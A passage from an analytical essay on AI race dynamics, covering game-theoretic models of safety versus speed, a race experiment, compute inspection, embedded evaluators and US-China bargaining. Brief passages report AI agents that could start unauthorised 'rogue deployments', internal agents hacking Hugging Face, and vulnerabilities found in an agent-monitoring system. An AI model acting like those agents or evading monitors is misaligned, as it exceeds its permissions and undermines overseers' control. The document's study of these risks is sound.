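| A leads by 0.69 | Only B is correct; A thinks they are level | 0.50 | 0.36 | 51% |
| Level | Both think A leads by 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Level | Each thinks it leads by 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Level | Each thinks it trails by 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 64% |

When there really is a gap, almost all the added risk from misjudging it comes from the leader's mistake. If both sides wrongly think they are level, correcting only the leader's belief reduces the risk from 50 to 23 percent, but correcting only the laggard's raises it slightly, because a laggard that learns it is behind becomes more reckless. So if the United States is ahead and underrates its lead, it matters much more that Washington finds out than that Beijing does.

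A false belief that one party is ahead is also dangerous when the parties are equally capable. The supposed leader takes so much care that it loses 87 percent of the time, usually to the party that took little care because it thought it was behind.

In Fearon's account of war, shared overconfidence can prevent a settlement. In the AI race, it makes the race safer, because each party thinks it is far enough ahead to take more care. The race is most dangerous when both think they are losing.

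These numbers are hard to translate into months. A gap of 1 equals the performance a party gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety meant a year's delay, a gap of 0.69 would be about eight months. On that assumption, a known lead of three months would mean a 47 percent risk of disaster, and a known lead of ten months would mean a 23 percent risk. Uncertainty about the American lead would then matter a great deal. But nobody has measured how much performance complete safety would sacrifice or how decisive the race is, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

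So far each party has chosen its safety level alone, but they might instead be able to sign an enforceable agreement to be completely safe. If neither side leads and both know it, the agreement raises each side's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. With a known gap of 0.69, it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.94 but lowers the laggard's from 0.11 to 0.06. The laggard would refuse because its best chance of winning is to cut precautions while the leader is being careful, and the agreement would prevent that.

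Misjudgement could therefore prevent an agreement in this model. Two evenly matched parties that wrongly believed one was far ahead would not sign an agreement that would benefit both, although they would sign it if their beliefs were accurate. If the gap is real, knowing about it makes the race safer but an agreement harder to reach. The leader might have to offer the laggard something in return, such as a share of its knowledge.

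Enforcement would matter even between equals, because if one party kept the agreement, the other could secretly lower its safety level to 0.8 and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.55.

### Mistakes about the race itself

The parties can also be wrong about decisiveness. Level rivals with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 2 / *m*, where *m* is decisiveness. If decisiveness is really 2, they can be completely safe, but if both think it is 4, they choose 0.5 and face a needless 50 percent risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded talk of rapid and certain progress could lead states to take unnecessary risks.

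Beliefs about whether a race is decisive can change quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. US spending on the Manhattan Project rose sharply, reaching 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944. Companies that think they know how to turn more compute into more capability may now see AI as a decisive race for similar reasons.

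Another simplification is that only the winner's precautions matter. AI companies release their models whether or not they finish first, so the loser can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when safety depends on both parties, both are less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. In the example with level rivals, giving both parties' precautions equal weight raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent.

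They also find that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disaster takes less care when its rival is indifferent to disaster. They think democracies will usually care more about avoiding it than autocracies. If American leaders believe this about China, they could cut precautions because they expect China to be reckless, even if it is not.

Lower enmity makes everyone safer in both models. In the example with level rivals, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 is enough for both to choose complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to do this, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If they all promised half, and valued the causes that received it as much as their own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. The paper finds that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning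 one another's capabilities. The main difficulty may be enforcement, since a winner could become powerful enough to ignore the promise.

### When a laggard gambles

In the worked example, a laggard takes more risks than a leader, but a race with a clear leader is still safer than a close one because the laggard seldom wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a close race could instead be safer.

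In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology and repeatedly decide whether to use it or wait. Knowledge has three levels, and the technology is completely safe at the third. Before that, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. In one example, each use of the most powerful version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 percent for a version one level weaker.

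If the laggard is at level 1 and the leader at level 2, the laggard can only use the level 1 version, which carries an 11 percent risk. Catching up would let it use something equally powerful with a 1 percent risk. Catching up therefore makes a laggard safer if it would have accepted the 11 percent risk anyway.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on how much it would mind losing and how well its weaker technology works. If it would mind enough and the technology works well enough, it does not wait, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The leader may also use the technology early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is only moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare the three positions to those of runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level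 have little need to cheat, and those far behind give up, but a runner in between may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

A country that wanted to reduce the danger could therefore help a capable, hostile laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Choosing between these opposite policies requires a good estimate of the gap. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to try to reduce enmity.

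The result also depends on how the laggard catches up. In the model, a state that learns to build something more powerful also learns to use weaker versions more safely. A company that catches up by distillation might copy the leader's capabilities without learning how to control them, and would be no safer than before.

Making the technology less dangerous can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster from each use is below about 17 percent. Above that level the laggard holds back until it catches up, and above about 20 percent the leader waits as well. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. The outcome would be even worse if the states only believed the danger had fallen.

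### When a pause is in a state's interest

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, losing to a rival is better than a disaster unless enmity is at its maximum, when the two are equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing, even to the bitterest rival. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The paper assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and it measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

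This produces four strategic situations. In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low technical uncertainty (0.1 on their scale, equivalent to a decisiveness of 10).

| Cost of catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | Level rivals | One leads by 0.2 |
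|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

At a cost of 3, a mistaken belief in a gap could prevent a pause. Two equally capable states could both pause if they trusted each other, but if they thought one was ahead by 0.2, the one believed to be behind would race whatever the other did. Correcting the belief would make a pause possible without guaranteeing it. At a cost of 5, the same mistake would help bring about a pause, because the state believed to be ahead would pause whatever the other did, and the other would then prefer to pause too. At a cost of 1 or 10, a mistake about a gap of this size doesn't change what the states do.

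Technical uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because states are less tempted to race when neither is sure that racing would bring victory. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the minimum cost at which evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues leave out uncertainty about the gap itself. They expect it would make a pause more likely, as Armstrong's "curse of too much information" might suggest. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it could make a pause either more or less likely.

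They also argue that concern about AI is rising among experts, governments and the public, which would lead states to give more weight to avoiding catastrophe and bring a pause closer. But polls and declarations do not show how much weight a government would give it, and the outcome depends heavily on that. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely.

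Others have reached different conclusions about which game states are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race as a problem of trust. They argue that a race would be so dangerous, partly because it could upset the balance between nuclear powers, that states should prefer slow, cooperative development. A RAND model that includes both the benefits of moving first and the dangers suggests that states will still have an incentive to accelerate. Both sides could agree about the capability gap and still disagree about this incentive, because it depends heavily on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

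### The number of rivals

Most of these models have only two parties, but an AI company has to think about several competitors. In Armstrong's example with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 30 percent with two teams to 54 percent with five. The top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion using a different model. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the danger rises.

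When the number of companies passes a certain point, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Better information about its rivals would not stop such a company, because it need not be wrong about anything.

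In the same model, companies have a reason to commit to moving more slowly. If one company can convince its competitors that it will put more into safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. But a company that works in private may find this commitment hard to prove.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of companies. The risk may fall when there are few, because each can use some of the extra money or compute for safety, but it rises when there are many. Someone deciding whether to restrict compute would therefore need to know how many companies are serious competitors, as well as how many months separate them.

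### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a race. They based their game on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2019), in which developers who skip safety procedures move faster but risk a disaster of their own.

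Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, which the two shared if they were tied. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

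The results did not support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The design may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against an opponent who always chose safe development, a single unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize, which made the race extremely decisive in the terms of the formal models. In a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules implied, that round added a setback risk of only 7 percent in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group.

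The findings about relative position come from later analyses that the researchers had not planned. These analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The table shows results from the fullest regression, in which a positive coefficient means that unsafe development was more likely.

| Predictor of an unsafe choice | Coefficient | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
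| Each step ahead of the opponent, after both chose safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player's own last choice was unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |

The first coefficient means the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher after the opponent made one. Someone who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would have chosen it about 65 percent of the time after the opponent did. This fits the models, in which a party that expects its rival to cut precautions has a reason to do the same.

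The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was barely significant, and not significant in a version that left out players' first choices (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play (the two position coefficients sum to +0.17).

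Even the copying effect was less certain in another regression, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. Its coefficient fell to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), so part of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both people liked to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one choice on the next.

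They then built a computer model in which simple strategies spread when successful. When the maximum risk was low, players did best by always choosing unsafe development. When it was 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafely and then copy the opponent. At 90 percent, it was to start safely and then copy. If real developers behave at all like this, the first move matters a lot, because each side then copies the other.

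The experiment cannot show how false beliefs about who is ahead affect behavior, because players could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. It also left out shared danger, since players who cut corners risked a setback only for themselves and not for their opponents.

### Contests, surveys and games

Earlier research on contests broadly supports the idea that people take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise experiments in which participants took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who must announce how much they will try to lift. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those at the top and bottom took less. Stafford and colleagues predict a very similar pattern for capable laggards, although a weightlifter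 who fails does not harm anyone else's chances.

Surveys provide some evidence about the other important belief, how dangerous AI is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares public preferences for regulation in several countries. People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. However, in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and American respondents had no clear preference. The survey did not test whether telling people that their country is ahead or behind changes their views, though that would be easy to test.

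Simulation games come closer to the decisions that governments face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from games in which participants played companies and states. Those who had only public information were likely to have a limited or mistaken picture of what was happening. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete.

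Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. In most of the formal models, a laggard can cut precautions, wait or give up, but it cannot steal the leader's work. If theft is a realistic option, a leader that reveals how far ahead it is may calm its rivals but also attract thieves.

None of this research measures how a real government would react to news about its position. A player in an online game decides alone, within minutes, and risks a small payment, while a president has advisers who disagree, agencies that want larger budgets and the option of waiting for better intelligence. These differences could make a government more cautious than the players or, as in the missile gap, lead it to act on a threat that does not exist. Participants in simulation games may understand the pressures on a government better, but the lessons from those games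 are drawn from the whole experience of playing, not from comparing games that differed only in who was ahead.

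## Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The players in the online race could see how far ahead or behind they were, but AI companies cannot, because their rivals keep their best models private for weeks or months and leave much of their research unpublished. This secrecy leads companies to misjudge who is ahead. It can also prevent mutual restraint even when companies' beliefs are as accurate as the evidence allows.

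### Uncertainty without error

Suppose two AI companies are in a stag hunt. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Restraint then makes sense only if the rival has at least a two-thirds chance of restraining itself. Suppose also that six in ten companies in the rival's position would keep a promise to slow down, and that everyone knows this. A company then expects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 from restraint and 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6 from racing, so it races. Given what it knows, this is the right choice, even though its rival may well have been a company that would keep the promise.

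If the company could find out which kind of rival it faced, it would restrain itself with one kind and race against the other, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. The information is worth 0.6 to it, even though its original estimate was correct. The company could not learn this from a rival's promise, because a rival that meant to race would promise the same thing.

Uncertainty about capability has a similar effect. A company may know that its rival's best public model is three months behind its own best work, and correctly estimate that the rival's private work is one to five months ahead of that public model. The rival could then be anywhere from two months behind the company to two months ahead, so the company cannot tell whether it is in the lead. A delay that it could easily absorb if it were ahead would put it further behind if it were not.

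### How far private models are ahead

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside look at private models so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

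That finding concerns what private models might do, and Anthropic's own scores are a better guide to how many months ahead such models are. In November its top internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its top public one, a lead of about three months at the rate its internal record had been rising. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public models could therefore have underestimated the company's lead over open-weight developers by half.

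The lag before release varies by company and model. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, while OpenAI released a small version of o3 within weeks of announcing it. Outsiders cannot tell how typical these cases are of other companies.

The speed of a company's research is even harder to observe than its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 statements about AI doing the company's research. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about the use of its models. A competitor would want the same evidence to judge whether Anthropic was about to move far ahead.

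### Pacing when cheating stays hidden

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any moment while the more capable company is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

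A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The company discounts future profits at rate *r*. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three possibilities.

| Risk of disaster | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

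When the risk is low, both companies earn more if they both race than if they both pace, so they have no commercial reason to slow down. In the middle range both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead over a rival that never slows down gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. Above that range, the danger is so great that a leader gains from pacing briefly even against a rival that never slows down.

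Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, because companies then give up less growth by pacing.

As an example of what happens when companies can hide their work, let *g* = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 and λ = 0.15. The two limits are 0.1 and 0.2, so this case falls in the middle range. Joint pacing is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 5 to each company, and joint racing is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 4.

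Now suppose that each new model stays private for a deployment lag *L*, and that profits and danger begin only when the company deploys it. Each company paces as long as everything it can see is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else. A cheater can therefore race for *L* units of time before its rival responds. The value of cheating has two parts:

- While the rival is still pacing, the cheater collects (1 − e^(−0.15*L*)) / 0.15. The 0.15 in this expression is *r* − α + β*g* + λ.
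- After the rival finds out, both race, but the cheater keeps its lead. This part is worth 4e^(−0.15*L*).

Together they come to 6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15*L*). With no lag, cheating is worth 4, the same as an open race. It is worth 4.69 with a lag of 2 and 5.41 with a lag of 5. Pacing is worth 5, so cheating becomes the better option at a lag of about 3.1, by which time the cheater would have built a lead of about 1.6 units of capability. At longer lags, the threat to race in response comes too late to deter cheating.

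The two companies in this model start out knowing each other's capabilities exactly, and neither holds a false belief. If an agreement failed because the lag before they saw each other's new work was too long, exchanging accurate figures once would not fix it. They would need to keep seeing each other's new work soon after it was done.

The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger. The figures below come from the same formulas with only λ changed.

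| Risk of disaster (λ) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 or more | No limit |

If both companies thought the risk was 0.12 when it was actually 0.18, a lag of 3 would prevent pacing that would be possible if they knew the true risk. Pacing would again fail because they had misjudged the danger, not their rival. Even with accurate beliefs, they might not pace, because mutual racing remains possible at every lag.

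The companies can also wait too long to pause. Capabilities already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so companies that stop late give up growth without immediately becoming safe. With the original numbers and no lag, two equally capable companies would prefer to keep racing if they had already raced for more than about one unit of time past the threshold.

Nobody has measured these parameters for AI, so a lag of 3.1 cannot be translated into months. The model also leaves out the harms and benefits of private AI systems before a company deploys them. OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes, and companies use private systems to build better ones. Secret racing is therefore both riskier and more rewarding for the cheater than in the model.

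### Slow news and doubts about the rival

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines when companies will permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. Here the danger comes from developing the technology further, so stopping removes it, and each company can keep earning from what it has already built. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

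When monitoring is slow, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, carries on. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But monitoring may have to be very slow before this happens. In one example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes, and racing forever becomes self-sustaining only if the average delay in detecting a stop exceeds 15 units. Stopping together is worth 10 in that example and racing only about 1.2, so a company will stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival notices in time.

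Doubts about the rival's rationality are a bigger obstacle. Suppose each company thinks the other might never stop, whatever happens. The effect of faster monitoring then depends on the order in which they are supposed to stop. If one company has to stop first, faster monitoring helps, because a rational rival will follow sooner. If they have agreed to stop on the same date, it can hurt. Each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and waiting does less harm if the proof will arrive quickly.

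The table shows the result in the same example when each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational.

| Average delay in detecting a stop | What two rational companies do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Stop together on an agreed date, or race forever |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 | Race forever |
| Less than about 0.6 | Racing forever is no longer stable, because it pays to stop first |

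A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore wreck an agreement, while a larger improvement would make the agreement unnecessary. The 8 percent looks low because stopping together is very valuable in this example. With other numbers, more trust would be needed. Below about 5 percent, no speed of detection would help.

American officials who say that China won't pause are in effect placing it in the group that never stops. If they are wrong, their mistake could by itself prevent an agreement, even with better monitoring. Justified uncertainty about whether China would pause can create the same obstacle.

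### What inspection gives away

The openness that these results seem to favor can also help a rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection must be intrusive enough to reveal cheating without exposing secrets that a rival can exploit. Sometimes no form of inspection does both, and states then continue to arm even if they would all prefer a limit and none intends to cheat. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States could also have helped it to attack.

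SALT I avoided this problem because satellites could count launchers without revealing how the missiles worked.

Fudenberg and Koh's worked example gives a rough idea of how much secrecy companies would give up in order to pace. Pacing was worth 5 and racing 4. If the companies could not pace without inspection, each would accept inspection only if the secrets it exposed were worth less than 1, a fifth of the value of pacing. A leader usually has more secrets to lose than a laggard, so it might refuse inspection that the laggard would accept.

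**Chip counting** would be one of the less intrusive methods. Governments could require manufacturers to report where each advanced chip goes, and inspectors could check samples by serial number. The count would show how much compute a country or company had, but not how it used that compute. The next table estimates how many chips various training runs would need if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and was in use 40 percent of the time.

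| Training run | Calculations | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

Inspectors would be unlikely to overlook 160,000 chips. But if a country had a million chips and inspectors missed 1 percent, those 10,000 chips could handle five training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's at once. Counting chips would therefore work better for enforcing a limit on total compute, or on the largest runs, than for enforcing a limit on capability. The count would also have to include chips that companies rent abroad.

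A complete chip register would also reveal where a country's compute is. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying each other's data centres. A government that takes such threats seriously would see the register as a list of targets. Disclosure would add little risk for the largest sites, which are already visible in satellite images, and more for small or secret ones.

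**Data-centre inspection** could reveal more about how companies use their chips, but inspectors would have difficulty telling a forbidden training run from research experiments or serving customers, since all three can use the same machines. Electricity use and network traffic might give clues. To be confident, inspectors would probably need records of the work, and perhaps the code or the model itself. The code could reveal valuable training methods, and anyone who copied the model's parameters would have the whole model, much more than a rival can get by distillation.

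One way to reduce this exposure would be to install sealed equipment that reports only agreed information, such as whether any training run has exceeded a limit. The equipment would have to resist tampering by the building's owner, who would need to be sure that it was not a spying device.

### Embedded evaluators, promised and actual

An embedded evaluator might avoid some of these problems, because a person with broad access can report a conclusion without publishing the evidence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's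 chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

The negotiations that followed were largely about confidentiality. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started work.

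OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of the agreements. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or period** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
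| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them private, and selected internal tests |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
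| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No results about private models |

METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the study's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

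Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI also said that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

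In a later post, Mowshowitz attributes the shortfall at both companies to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to protect. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Protecting intellectual property probably does not explain the whole shortfall at OpenAI, though, since Anthropic also has valuable secrets and has given METR considerably more freedom.

Some restrictions on outside evaluators have a plausible security purpose. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone with that knowledge could do serious damage, so OpenAI has reason to vet evaluators. But a company that approves each evaluator can also reject those most likely to embarrass it.

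Commercial ties also threaten evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have good reason to discount a reassuring report from an evaluator that depended on the developer for business.

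Access is also of limited use without enough time and staff. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident and had a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or eliminate the lag before rivals learn of private progress. Current arrangements do little to shorten it. Transluce cannot publish what it finds about private models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute and training as an example of what the company cannot share publicly, but a competitor would need that information to check whether Anthropic was pacing. Even permitted publication takes time. METR's reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report appeared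 on 20 October and 5 November.

Companies could give rivals better information by having an evaluator certify every month that they had stayed within an agreed limit, without disclosing anything else. METR's access at Anthropic may already be broad enough for some certificates of this kind. Its access at OpenAI is too narrow, because an evaluator who can examine only one training run cannot rule out another that exceeded the limit.

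## Bargaining between the United States and China over who keeps the lead

The American and Chinese governments might not agree on a limit even if reliable evaluators told them exactly how far apart they were in AI, because almost any limit affects who will be ahead when it ends. Since 2023, their talks have produced a plan for reporting accidents and two understandings about human control of weapons, but no limit on what either country may develop.

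### Why knowing the gap may not be enough

Suppose both governments know that China is seven months behind the United States. If both stop large training runs on the same day, the United States keeps its lead, so Chinese leaders have reason to reject that plan. American leaders have reason to reject a plan in which the United States pauses for seven months while China catches up.

The two governments may also disagree about how the gap will change. Suppose a freeze would hold it at today's seven months. China would see that as a loss of four months if it expects to narrow the gap to three, and the United States would see it as a loss of six if it expects to widen the gap to 13. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, but even a perfect measurement of today's gap would not show which.

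In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon divided cooperation into two problems: states first have to choose among possible deals, then enforce the one they chose. A deal is easier to enforce if both sides care about the future, since a cheater has more to lose. But caring about the future also gives both sides more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer.

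Suppose a deal on American terms is worth 6 a year to the United States and 4 to China, a deal on Chinese terms is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, and no deal is worth 2 a year to each. If the rules will matter for ten years, accepting the worse terms now brings a total of 40. Holding out for *w* years and then getting the better terms brings 2*w* + 6(10 − *w*), which is more than 40 if the rival gives in in less than five years. If the rules will matter for only two years, holding out is better only if the rival gives in in less than one. Better verification might therefore slow bargaining over AI, because it would make a deal more likely to last.

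The commitment problem can stop a deal even if both sides like its terms. China could sincerely agree to stay behind but have a strong reason to break the agreement once it could make better chips. The United States could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but it might not need China's cooperation after building it. Both governments may foresee this and refuse to sign.

Concern about relative gains can also stop a deal. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much it cares about the gap. If a freeze is worth 4 to China and 6 to the United States, China's utility is 4 − 2*k*, and it refuses when *k* is above 2. Grieco thought states would accept deals that kept gains balanced. In AI, the two states could disagree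 about what is balanced. The United States could call an equal slowdown balanced, and China could object that it preserves the American lead.

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are many states, because a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival falls behind others that do. This gives little reason for optimism about AI, since only two countries build most of the best models. Robert Powell's objection in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) fits AI better. Powell showed that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. They worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them to attack or threaten, and worry less when using force would hurt the rival more than it helped. On this view, a lead in hacking should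 make an agreement much harder to reach than a lead in translation would.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might make restraint more attractive by sharing technical knowledge with a laggard that gives up dangerous development in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examined such a deal in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

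The race model with an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4 roughly shows the gaps at which this could work. The table assumes that complete safety sets a party back a year and that both sides can enforce an agreement to be completely safe. Each side wants the best chance of winning without a disaster.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of a safe win if both race | Its chance if both are completely safe | Months of lead the leader must give up | Most it would give up |
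|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% | 27% | None | All 3 |
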